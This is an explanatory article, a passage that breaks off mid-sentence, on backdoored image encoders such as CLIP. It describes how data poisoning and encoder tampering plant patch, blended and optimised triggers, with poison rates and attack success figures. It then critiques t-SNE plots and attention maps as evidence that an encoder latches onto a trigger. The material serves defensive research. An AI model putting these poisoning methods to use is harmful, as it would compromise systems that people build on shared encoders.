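# Attention maps and t-SNE plots as evidence that a backdoored image encoder has latched onto a trigger

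## Backdoored image encoders and the two pictures used to inspect them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the image's embedding. A search tool and a classifier can both use embeddings from the same encoder. Training a good encoder is expensive, so many developers download one.

An encoder has a backdoor when someone has interfered with its training so that a particular added pattern, the trigger, changes the embedding of any image that carries it, while other images get normal embeddings. Researchers often write that such an encoder "latches onto" the trigger, and they support this claim with two pictures. One is a heatmap of attention in the network's last layer. The other is a t-SNE scatter plot in which triggered images (test images with the trigger added) cluster together regardless of what they show.

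### Embeddings and CLIP

The closeness of one embedding to another matters more than any single number in it, which rarely means much by itself. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the cosine similarity equals their inner product, and the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice the similarity.

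Much of the work on backdoored encoders attacks CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Both encoders output vectors in the same space, so one can measure how similar an image is to a sentence.

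This makes it possible to classify images without labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for every class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and embeds the captions with the text encoder. Each new image is assigned to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's own. The best CLIP model of 2021 classified 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Only the ranking of the similarities affects the result, so an image of a dog whose embedding is slightly closer to "a photo of a banana" than to any other caption is classified as a banana, just as it would be if its embedding matched the banana caption exactly.

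### How contrastive training ties a trigger to a class

CLIP's training is contrastive: it raises the similarity of things that belong together and lowers the similarity of things that do not. Each step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs, 32,768 of them in CLIP's case. Of the N² ways to match an image with a caption, N are real. Write I_j for the embedding of the j-th image and T_k for that of the k-th caption, both of length one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

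$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

The first sum measures how strongly each image's own caption stands out among all captions in the batch, and the second does the same for each caption among the images. The temperature τ, which is also learned during training, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the weights. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight.

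Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to poison the training data of a CLIP-like model. They pasted a 16×16-pixel checkerboard patch onto assorted images and paired each image with a caption that named the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to images with the patch. They found these captions by searching the training set for the class name.

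Suppose the target is "banana", and one poisoned training image shows a church and another a bicycle, both with captions about bananas. To reduce the loss on these pairs, training has to move the image embeddings towards the banana captions. The church cannot serve as the cue, because thousands of clean church images have captions about churches, and the same goes for the bicycle. The patch can, because it appears in every poisoned image and in none of the clean ones. An encoder that shifts the embedding towards "banana" when the patch is present lowers the loss on every poisoned pair and barely raises it on the clean ones.

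Training can also lower the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. That would spoil the attack, which is meant to change the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because moving all the caption embeddings is harder than moving the embeddings of images that share one patch. In their experiments, poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to give any two triggered images a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for a typical pair of natural images.

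The loss also affects how much information about the church remains in the triggered image's embedding. Its denominator penalises similarity between that image and every other caption in the batch, including any that would suit a church. This pushes training to weaken the parts of the embedding that match captions about the image's real content. There is no such pressure to erase content that none of those captions describe, and training can stop once the image is comfortably more similar to the banana caption than to the others.

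The attack also works on encoders trained without captions. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned encoders that learn from images alone, by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies (crops, for instance) of the same image. They pasted a patch onto half of the Rottweiler images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, or 0.5% of all images in the subset, and changed nothing else. They then added the patch to every validation image. A classifier on top of one backdoored encoder wrongly labelled 966 of these images as Rottweilers, compared with 32 when the encoder was trained on clean data. Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch is an easy feature to match because it is rigid and nearly identical in both copies, so training produces a detector for it and associates that detector with the only class where the patch occurs. One of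 their control experiments fits this hypothesis, since the attack failed when the patch appeared in only one of the two copies.

### Ways in

Web data is the obvious place to plant a backdoor, since nobody inspects hundreds of millions of scraped images by hand. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of a training set, or 300 images out of 3 million, and about half of their attacks on a zero-shot classifier succeeded. The attacker doesn't need access to the training run or knowledge of the network.

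The other route is to tamper with a finished encoder and release it for reuse. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, consider two attackers: a provider who plants a backdoor in its own encoder, and a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Their method adjusts the encoder directly, without poisoned captions, so that triggered images get embeddings similar to those of a few reference images of the target class, while clean images keep roughly the same embeddings as before. They applied it to encoders released by Google and OpenAI. Because the attack optimises for clustering, a plot that shows the triggered images in one clump confirms that the optimisation worked. The same clump would be more informative in an encoder poisoned through web data.

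*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a January 2026 survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy, also covers federated training, in which many parties train one encoder together without pooling their data. A malicious participant can corrupt the shared encoder.

### Kinds of trigger

The patch trigger, which covers a small area of the image, goes back to *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They built a classifier of US street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a special sticker. Later papers call almost any trigger of this type "BadNet". In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) use a 16×16 square of random noise at a random place in the image.

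A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. The idea comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Its attacks on face recognition systems succeeded more than 90% of the time with only about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of some 600,000. In the CleanCLIP experiments, the triggered image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.2 times a fixed noise pattern. Warping triggers distort the image instead of adding a pattern. WaNet, the standard example, bends the image slightly along a grid and leaves its content recognisable. Both kinds are a problem for heatmaps because there is no single spot where attention to the trigger could concentrate.

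With an optimised trigger, the attacker computes the pattern instead of picking it. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, start from a clean CLIP model and tune the pattern until images that carry it already lie near the target class, "banana", close to both captions about bananas and photographs of real ones. They then train the backdoor into the model. The encoder's weights need to change less, which makes the backdoor harder to detect and harder to remove by further training on clean data. An optimised trigger also complicates comparison with a reference encoder, which has no backdoor but is given the same triggered images, because some of the shift towards "banana" should appear there too.

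### Measuring a backdoor

Papers report clean accuracy and attack success rate for nearly every attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the system classifies correctly; a large drop would reveal the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the system assigns to the target class. Excluding target-class images matters more when the benchmark has few classes. If they were included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes, but only 0.1% on one with a thousand.

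Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP model by training it further on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of which carried a patch. Attack success rose from 0% to 94.6%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, so a user who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

Both numbers depend on the classifier used with the encoder. The common alternative to zero-shot classification is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled images. A backdoor usually survives this training, even when the labelled images are clean. For a CLIP model that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on data with 1,500 patch-poisoned images, attack success was 99.94% with zero-shot classification and 89.81% with a linear probe. However, Carlini and Terzis found that a zero-shot classifier can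 be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder is not, and they left the reason as an open question. Linear probes can also be used to inspect the embeddings of triggered images. If a probe can recover an image's true class from its embedding, the embedding still contains information about the image's content.

### Inside a vision transformer

A t-SNE plot needs only embeddings, so it works for any encoder. The usual attention map needs a vision transformer, the architecture introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). This network cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels square gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. (These are unrelated to the attacker's patch, which may overlap several of them.) The network adds position information and one extra vector, the class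 token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The final state of the class token becomes the image's embedding. In CLIP, a linear layer first maps it into the space shared with text.

A stack of layers lies in between, 12 in the Base model. Each layer has an attention stage followed by an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes every position separately. The attention stage lets positions exchange information. For each position, it computes a set of weights over all positions and uses them to mix what those positions hold. Each layer does this several times in parallel, using attention heads that each have their own weights. The Base model has 12 heads per layer. Both stages add their results to what the position already held, so its vector also carries information forward from earlier layers.

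Some CLIP models lack this structure. Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional encoders and three vision transformers, and the convolutional encoders use attention only once, to pool the image at the end. Carlini and Terzis used a convolutional encoder, as did Bansal and colleagues in CleanCLIP, so the best-known early results on backdoored CLIP come from networks with no class token whose attention could be mapped.

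### The two pictures

A last-layer attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch of an image in the encoder's final layer. Researchers usually average these weights over the heads and overlay them on the image as colours. On a clean photograph of a dog, they hope the map highlights the dog. If they add a patch trigger to the corner and the map highlights the corner instead of the dog, people cite this as evidence that the encoder has latched onto the trigger. Each map covers only one image and only one of the many steps that produce its embedding.

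A t-SNE plot shows how an encoder embeds a whole collection of images. The researcher embeds a few hundred clean images and the same images with the trigger added, and t-SNE places the embeddings on a plane, keeping near neighbours close together where possible. Bansal and colleagues did this with 500 ImageNet images and a blended trigger. The triggered images formed a cluster separate from the originals, and the paper supports the plot with a measured distance between each image and its triggered copy. The claim that the encoder has latched onto the trigger rests on images of different things, such as dogs, churches and bicycles, clustering together once they all carry the same pattern.

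Both pictures normally require images that contain the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor can add the trigger to any image, and usually has a clean encoder for comparison as well. Liang and colleagues assume that someone who downloads an unfamiliar encoder has all of its weights and perhaps some clean data, which is enough to draw either picture for clean images. But a competent backdoor hardly affects clean images, so the pictures would look ordinary. To see the backdoor's effect, the user would normally need the trigger, which attackers have every reason to keep secret, and a similar object may not work. In the face recognition attack of Chen and colleagues, one pair of reading glasses set off the backdoor and a different pair did not. Some detection methods try to find an unknown trigger from maps of what influenced the output, but this is harder than illustrating a known one.

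Someone who holds the training data is in between, because that data includes the poisoned images. Bansal and colleagues tried to find these images by using a clean CLIP model to flag the image-caption pairs that matched worst. This caught 64.66% of 1,500 images with a patch trigger and 54.26% of those with a blended trigger. When the attacker had added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so that the captions still matched the images, it caught 3 of 1,500.

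## What it means for an encoder to latch onto a trigger

The phrase "latch onto" goes back to the CleanCLIP paper of 2023. Bansal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered images from a poisoned CLIP model and concluded that the model "had latched on to the spurious correlation" between the trigger and the target label. They then made the stronger claim that the model focuses only on the trigger and ignores the image's true label. The phrase combines at least six claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

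### Six claims and how to measure them

| Claim | Measure | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger changes the output | Attack success rate | The same images without the trigger |
| The trigger moves the embedding | Cosine or distance between an image and its triggered copy | The same pairs in a reference encoder |
| The trigger draws different images together | Mean cosine over all pairs of triggered images | The same images without the trigger, and the triggered images in a reference encoder |
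| The trigger moves images to the target class | Cosine with the target's captions and with photographs of the target | Captions and photographs of other classes |
| The embedding no longer encodes the content | Accuracy of a linear probe on triggered images | The probe's accuracy on clean images, and on triggered images in a reference encoder |
| A particular internal route carries the effect | Intervention: block or alter the route, then measure again | The same intervention elsewhere in the network |

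The reference encoder appears in several rows because a trigger also changes the picture, and even an encoder without a backdoor responds to changes such as a noisy square in the corner or a haze over the whole image. Only the response beyond that level is due to the backdoor.

Attack success rate is the easiest of these to measure, but you can learn little about the embedding from it, because a small movement can be enough to change which caption ranks highest. Suppose the captions "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a banana" have a cosine similarity of 0.7. A trigger that turns an image's embedding by 8 degrees leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, yet it can change the gap between the image's similarities to the two captions by up to about 0.11. If the church caption was ahead by 0.05, a shift that large would put the banana caption first.

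A large movement, for its part, does not imply that triggered images gather in one place. A trigger could push every image in a different direction, and the images would then be far from their originals and no closer to one another. The direct measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of triggered images. For 500 images that means 124,750 pairs, but there is a shortcut. If n embeddings of length one have the average vector m, their mean pairwise cosine is

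$$\frac{n\lVert m\rVert^2-1}{n-1}$$

so the length of the average vector is all one needs. Carlini and Terzis's figure of 0.78 for triggered images, against about 0.1 for natural ones, is a measurement of this kind. Bansal and colleagues give no such number and rely on the plot for this claim.

"Moves to the target class" is ambiguous in CLIP, because a class has both captions and photographs. The training loss compares images only with captions, so it doesn't directly pull a church photograph containing the trigger towards a photograph of a banana. Both photographs may be close to the banana captions and still be far from each other. If two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same caption, their cosine similarity with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

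The embedding still encodes the content if the content can be recovered from it. A successful linear probe shows that it can. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be present in a form that this probe cannot decode. Even a successful probe doesn't show that any other system uses the information.

The claim about an internal route concerns how the encoder computes its embeddings, while the other five concern only the embeddings and what a classifier does with them. Two encoders could produce identical embeddings for every image but compute them differently. For example, the class token in one encoder might pick up the trigger from the patch itself in the last layer, while earlier layers in the other might already have spread the trigger's effect over many positions. Testing this claim requires an intervention because no measurement on the finished embeddings can distinguish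 the two encoders.

### The distances in the CleanCLIP study

CleanCLIP is mainly about removing backdoors, and its introduction uses the plot of triggered images as motivation. Bansal and colleagues trained the encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned images from the web. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained for 64 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128. They added a blended trigger to 1,500 randomly chosen images and replaced their captions with ones about bananas. The resulting model classified 99.45% of triggered images from other classes as "banana". It classified only 18.33% of clean ImageNet images correctly because the training set was small, and their models with other triggers did about as well on clean images.

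For each of the 500 ImageNet images in the plot, they measured how far apart the encoder placed the image and its triggered copy, using

$$d = 2-2\cos(\text{image},\ \text{triggered copy})$$

This squared distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones, with 2 for embeddings at right angles. The paper reports the average of d over the 500 pairs. Since the cosine is simply 1 − d/2, an average distance converts exactly into an average cosine:

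| Encoder | Average d | Average cosine | Attack success, blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.80 | not given |
| Trained on poisoned data | 1.62 | 0.19 | 99.45% |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 | 9.8% |
| Poisoned, then supervised finetuning | 0.71 | 0.645 | 0% |

The last two rows show attempts to remove the backdoor by further training on clean data. CleanCLIP continues contrastive training on 100,000 clean image–caption pairs and adds a second objective, which matches each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. Most of the reduction in attack success comes from this second objective, since continued contrastive training alone left attack success at 99.0%. Supervised finetuning drops the captions and trains the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, 50 per class.

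The blended trigger reduces the picture's contrast by a fifth and adds grain. A clean encoder, which has never seen the trigger, turns the embedding about 37 degrees in response (a cosine of 0.80), while the poisoned encoder turns it about 79 degrees. The backdoor clearly adds a great deal, but it does not account for all 79 degrees. The comparison with a clean encoder makes this the best-supported part of the study.

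In the two repaired encoders, the distance between triggered images and their originals is only loosely connected to attack success. Triggered images lie further from their originals after supervised finetuning than after CleanCLIP, yet the attack never succeeds after finetuning and still succeeds about a tenth of the time after CleanCLIP. The two success rates are not perfectly comparable, because one comes from a trained classification layer and the other from captions. Still, an encoder can respond quite strongly to a trigger even when no triggered images are classified as the target class.

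In the paper's appendix, the triggered images in a poisoned model formed their own cluster, while clean photographs of bananas sat among the other clean images. The distance between the triggered images and the banana photographs was 1.5 (a cosine of 0.25), and it fell to 0.5 (a cosine of 0.75) after cleaning. The trigger isn't named, but for every trigger in the paper the attack succeeded at least 83% of the time before cleaning and at most about 11% afterwards. So the triggered images were far from real bananas when the model classified most of them as bananas, and close to them once it had largely stopped doing so. A claim that the trigger moves images to the target class therefore has to specify whether it means the class's captions or its photographs.

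### From distance to disregarded content

Bansal and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences. Written out as steps, it runs as follows.

1. An image and its triggered copy belong to the same class and share most of their raw information, so a good encoder should place them close together.
2. An encoder trained on clean data does so (d = 0.4).
3. The poisoned encoder places them far apart (d = 1.62) and puts the triggered images together in one cluster.
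4. The poisoned encoder has therefore latched on to the correlation between trigger and target label, because this reduced its training loss.
5. Consequently it looks only at the trigger, "disregarding all the information about the ground truth label of the image".
6. As a result, it predicts the target label for about 99% of triggered images.

The first four steps hold up reasonably well. The second step measures how much a clean encoder's output moves, which answers the objection to the first that an encoder need not ignore a visible change. The fourth is a claim about training, and the appendix has further evidence for it. In a run with 300 poisoned images among the 3 million, Bansal and colleagues tracked the similarity between images and their captions. It rose much faster for the poisoned pairs than for clean ones, with a patch trigger as well as a blended one. The model evidently learned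 the association between trigger and caption easily and early.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because an encoder can respond strongly to one thing and still respond to another. The distance in step 3 measures how far each triggered image's vector is from that of its original, but not what information the triggered image's vector contains. The cluster shows that the vectors of triggered images have a lot in common, but they could still differ in smaller ways that reflect whether the image shows a church, a dog or a bicycle.

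According to the sixth step, the attack success rate is a consequence of lost content. Lost content would explain the rate, but so would the much weaker hypothesis that the trigger raises the banana captions above all others in the ranking.

The fifth step is nearly true as a claim about the output of one classifier. If a classifier gives the same answer for 99.45% of images, its answer carries almost no information about what they show, and the attack success rate is enough to establish this. The step is doubtful as a claim about the embedding, which other systems may use in other ways. A company that builds its own classifier on the encoder, or searches its embeddings for similar pictures, wants to know what information the embeddings contain.

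The repaired encoders also don't show whether the poisoned encoder's embeddings contained the content of triggered images. After supervised finetuning, the encoder classified about 41% of clean images correctly and the trigger no longer worked. But finetuning changed the weights of the whole encoder, so it may have rebuilt an ability to represent this content, which the poisoned encoder lacked. Finding out what the poisoned encoder's embeddings contain requires examining them without changing the encoder's weights.

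### Two toy encoders with the same distance

A toy model shows how little the distance settles. It is an illustration with invented vectors and describes no real encoder. Let c be the embedding of a clean image, a vector of length one that stands for the image's content. Let t be another vector of length one, the same for all images and at right angles to every possible c. Suppose the trigger adds t with strength β, after which the encoder rescales the result to length one:

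$$e=\frac{c+\beta t}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

The cosine between the triggered embedding e and the clean embedding c is then

$$\cos(e,c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.19, the value for the poisoned encoder in the CleanCLIP study, gives β ≈ 5.2. The trigger's contribution is about five times as long as that of the content. For two triggered images with contents c₁ and c₂, the cosine is

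$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}$$

which comes to about 0.96 even if the two contents are completely unrelated, with c₁ · c₂ = 0. So this toy encoder reproduces the published observations: triggered images lie far from their originals and very close to one another.

It also reproduces the attack. Suppose a church image's clean embedding has a similarity of 0.3 with the church caption and 0.1 with the banana caption. For the triggered image to be classified as a banana, the banana caption must gain 0.2 on the church caption before rescaling. The trigger contributes 5.2 times the banana caption's component along t, so a component of about 0.04 is enough. Poisoned training would give the banana captions such a component because it pulls them and the triggered images towards each other.

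Still, no content is lost. Removing the part of e that lies along t leaves c divided by about 5.3, and rescaling that to length one restores the clean embedding exactly, for every image. A linear classifier whose weights have no component along t works without the rescaling. It ranks the classes for a triggered image just as it does for the clean one, so its accuracy is the same on both.

Clean embeddings usually share a component, and Carlini and Terzis's similarity of about 0.1 between typical natural images would result if that component were 0.32 along a direction m. Another toy encoder has clean embeddings of this kind and maps every triggered image, whatever it shows, to the single vector 0.6m + 0.8t. The cosine with any clean embedding is then 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19 again, and d is again 1.62. Every triggered image has the same embedding, so no processing of that embedding can recover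 what the image showed.

One of these encoders keeps all of the content and the other keeps none of it, and the CleanCLIP distance is the same for both. The mean pairwise cosine is 0.96 in one case and 1 in the other, and a reader would have trouble telling two such values apart on a plot. (What t-SNE does with the small differences that remain is a matter of nearest neighbours, and needs a separate calculation.)

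A real encoder probably falls somewhere in between. The first toy model assumes that the trigger adds exactly the same vector every time, which makes classes easier to tell apart. If the added vector varied from image to image by a tenth of its length, the variation would be about 0.5, half the length of the content itself, and it would make classes harder to tell apart wherever it overlapped with the directions that encode content. The contrastive loss also favors weakening whatever in a poisoned image's embedding matches captions about its real content. One has to measure how much of that content survives.

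### What a linear probe recovers

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) reports relevant measurements. It attributes CLIP's vulnerability to encoding more than the patterns that help predict a dataset's classes, which makes the model's embeddings sensitive to small input changes and easy for a trigger to reshape. This is almost the reverse of the diagnosis in the CleanCLIP paper, where Bansal and colleagues describe a backdoored encoder as representing only the trigger.

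Zhang and colleagues report how often a backdoored CLIP model classifies triggered images as what they really show. They do so for zero-shot classification and for a linear probe on the same kind of encoder, along with the probe's attack success rate:

| Attack | Zero-shot accuracy on triggered images | Probe accuracy on triggered images | Probe attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 10.36% | 28.02% | 3.05% |
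| Blended | 1.05% | 14.94% | 5.52% |
| BadCLIP (optimised) | 0.18% | 5.64% | 99.70% |

The paper's appendix lists the probe's training settings as stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9, and batches of 32, for 40 epochs. It doesn't state which images were used. But a defender might train such a probe, and defenders in this paper have only clean data, so the probe must have been trained on clean embeddings. It would then have had to find the content in a triggered embedding without having been trained on any triggered images with correct labels.

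Under these conditions, the figures for the patch and blended triggers are strong evidence that content survives. If an encoder gave every triggered image the same embedding, as the second toy encoder does, any classifier would give them all the same answer and be right 0.1% of the time on a benchmark with a thousand equally large classes. An accuracy of 14.94% is far above that. The trigger is the same in every image, so it can't help the probe identify the true class, and the accuracy above 0.1% must come from the content.

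The two accuracies also give a lower limit on how many triggered images zero-shot classification got wrong, because of the attack or for some other reason, even though the encoder kept their content. With the patch trigger, the probe is right on 28.02% of images and zero-shot classification on 10.36%, so only the probe was right on at least 17.66% of them. The corresponding figure for the blended trigger is 13.89%. The backdoor doesn't account for all of this gain, because a trained probe is often the better classifier on clean images too. In the CleanCLIP experiments, probes reached about 40% on clean ImageNet images, while zero-shot classification reached 19%. The gain still shows that the encoder kept the content, because even a better classifier can only find content that is there.

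These results refute the general claim that a backdoored encoder discards everything about the true label, but they don't rule it out for the encoders in the CleanCLIP study, which had a different architecture. Bansal and colleagues also trained a probe on clean ImageNet data for their patch-poisoned model, and they mention similar behaviour with other attacks, but they report only attack success, not how often a probe identified the true content of triggered images. With the patch trigger, attack success was 89.81%, so the probe can have been right on at most about 10% of triggered images, compared with 40% of clean ones. This large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder lost the content.

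The toy model suggests why this reading could be wrong. Write w_k for the probe's weights for class k. Leaving aside any constant term and the common scaling, the score of class k for a triggered image is

$$w_k\cdot c+\beta\,(w_k\cdot t)$$

The first term is the score that the clean image would get. The second is the same for all triggered images, so it adds a fixed amount to the score for class k. In the ideal case this amount is zero, because clean images never vary along t and a probe trained on them learns no weight there. Real clean images will vary along t at least a little, and the probe's weights will reflect some of that variation. If the weights for one class exceed those for another by 0.1 along t, the first class gains about 0.5 over the second, which can easily outweigh the difference in content and make the probe misclassify images whose content is fully intact.

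A low score from a probe trained on clean images is therefore harder to interpret than a high one. One way to remove the ambiguity is to train the probe on triggered images with their true labels and test it on other triggered images, so that it can learn to ignore the direction t. This probe would recover everything from the first toy encoder and nothing from the second. Repeating the procedure on a reference encoder would show how much content the trigger hides just by covering or blurring the picture.

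### Why the attacks differ

Content seems to survive best with the patch trigger and worst with BadCLIP, the attack by Liang and colleagues that optimises its trigger pattern in advance. Several largely unrelated factors could produce this order.

Part of the difference comes from the images themselves. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the size used in the CleanCLIP experiments, covers about half a percent of a 224 by 224 image, while a blended trigger alters every pixel. A clean encoder would also lose some accuracy on images with the blended trigger, so that part of the loss should not be attributed to the backdoor.

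The backdoor also fails more often with the patch trigger than with the blended one. Zero-shot classification got 10.36% of patch-triggered images right, so the attack failed on those. Many of them would probably be easy for the probe too, because the trigger had moved their embeddings less or in a less harmful direction. With the blended trigger, only about 1% of images were classified correctly. Counting only the minimum share of images that the probe got right and zero-shot classification got wrong, the gap between the two triggers shrinks from 13 percentage points to under 4.

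The direction in which the trigger moves the embedding also matters. With the patch and blended triggers, Zhang and colleagues' probe made many mistakes but rarely predicted "banana". It put about 28% of images with the patch trigger in the right class and 3% in the target class, so nearly 70% went to other wrong classes. For the blended trigger, about 80% went to other wrong classes. These triggers therefore caused errors in the probe without moving its predictions to the target class, although they did move the zero-shot classifier's predictions there. In the toy model, the poisoned pairs give the banana captions a component along t, while the probe's weights for "banana" have almost none because the probe learned them from real bananas. This may explain why a zero-shot classifier can be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder is not, a question that Carlini and Terzis left open.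 It can't fully explain it, because Bansal and colleagues' probe also learned from clean images and did classify most triggered images as bananas.

It would help to know which wrong classes the probe chose. If most errors fell on a few classes regardless of what the images showed, the likely cause would be a fixed bonus of the kind described above, and more of the content might have survived than the accuracy suggests. If the probe mistook churches for castles and dogs for wolves, the content would have survived, but without enough detail to tell similar classes apart.

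BadCLIP should behave differently, because its trigger is tuned to bring images close to photographs of bananas as well as to captions about them. The toy model can represent this by replacing t with the content vector of a banana. A probe trained on clean images has learned to classify that vector as "banana", and with β around 5 the banana score is much higher than the others. This should give a high attack success rate, and the probe's is 99.70%. The toy encoder still encodes the church, which can be recovered by subtracting the banana vector, but a probe trained only on clean images has not learned to do that.

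The BadCLIP figures contradict each other. If the probe assigned 99.70% of triggered images from other classes to the target, it can have classified at most 0.30% of them correctly, and the few real target images in a large benchmark would hardly change the total. The reported accuracy is 5.64%, almost 19 times as high, so the two figures can't describe the same probe on the same images. It is unclear which is wrong. If the accuracy is right, some content survives this attack in a form that a clean-trained probe can use. If the attack success rate is right, the probe found almost none, which could be because the content was lost or because the banana score exceeded the correct class's score. There is good evidence that some content survives the patch and blended triggers, but whether any survives the optimised trigger remains an open question.

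## Last-layer attention maps of triggered images

Researchers usually support the claim about an internal route with an attention map that shows a bright trigger and a dim dog. Drawing the map involves several choices, and some of them can produce this picture even when the dog gets more attention than the trigger.

### From queries and keys to a heatmap

CLIP's ViT-B/32 is a Base-size model that divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 7 rows of 7 patches, which we call cells to avoid confusion with patch triggers. With the class token, the last layer has 50 positions, each holding a vector of 768 numbers.

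Each of the layer's 12 heads multiplies the class token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at every position by a second matrix to get a key. Queries and keys have 64 numbers each. The score of a position is the inner product of the query with that position's key, divided by √64 = 8. A function called softmax turns the 50 scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{h,j}=\frac{\exp(q_h\cdot k_{h,j}/8)}{\sum_{i=0}^{49}\exp(q_h\cdot k_{h,i}/8)}$$

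Here h is the head and j is the position, with j = 0 for the class token. Each head computes a row of weights for each of the 50 positions, but the map uses only the class token's row. No later layer mixes the positions, so the other 49 rows of the last layer do not affect the embedding.

If all scores are equal, every position gets 2% of the weight. The softmax magnifies differences between scores, so a position whose score is 2 higher than all the others gets 13%, and one whose score is 4 higher gets 53%.

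To draw the map, a researcher drops the class token's weight on itself, averages each of the other 49 weights across the heads and arranges the results in a 7 by 7 grid. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

### A small trigger on a coarse grid

Zhang and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 and put their 16 by 16 pixel patch trigger at a random place in the image. The trigger has a quarter of the area of a cell. It lies entirely in one cell 32% of the time, straddles two 49% of the time and straddles four 19% of the time. With uniform attention, the cells that contain part of the trigger would together get 2%, 4% or 8% of the weight, depending only on where the trigger lands.

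The encoder's patch size also matters. In the middle of the image, the same trigger lies inside the central cell of a ViT-B/32 but fills a quarter of each of four cells in a ViT-B/16, which has a 14×14 grid.

Enlarging the grid makes the map look more precise than it is. The usual method blends smoothly between the centres of neighbouring cells, so one bright cell becomes a blob up to 64 pixels wide, with up to 16 times the trigger's area. If the trigger sits in a corner of its cell, the brightest point is about 11 pixels from the trigger's centre. At best, therefore, such a map shows a blob that roughly covers the trigger.

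### How averaging and colours change the picture

Averaging over heads can hide a head that specialises in the trigger. If one head puts 60% of its weight on the trigger's cell and the other eleven each put 1% there, the average is 5.9%. Twelve heads that each put 5.9% there would give the same value on the map.

Specialised heads occur in backdoored text models. In the doctoral dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) describes heads that attend to a meaningful word such as "brilliant" in a clean sentence but switch to the trigger word when it is present. Other heads switch to the trigger from punctuation or words with little meaning. Seeing this in an image encoder would require drawing the 12 maps separately.

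The colours can mislead even more, because plotting software often stretches the colour scale so that the lowest weight in each image is blue and the highest is red. A map whose weights run from 1.9% to 2.3% then looks as dramatic as one whose weights run from 1% to 60%.

The same stretching can make an object seem to disappear. Suppose a dog covers 8 cells with a weight of 5% each, the other 41 cells have 1.4% each, and the class token keeps the remaining 2.6%. On the map, the dog is red. If a trigger in a background cell at the corner raises that cell's weight to 20%, and all other weights shrink in proportion, each dog cell falls to about 4.1%. On the new scale, which runs from 1.1% to 20%, that is only 15% of the way from blue to red. The whole dog still gets 32% of the attention, compared with 20% for the trigger, but the map shows a red corner and a bluish dog.

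Using one colour scale for all maps in a figure, with the values printed beside it, largely solves this problem.

### Other maps that papers call attention

Raw last-layer attention ignores what happened in earlier layers. By the time the class token reads a cell in the last layer, eleven rounds of mixing may have filled that position with information from elsewhere in the image. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention table A over the heads, mixes in the identity matrix I to account for what each position carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results for all layers:

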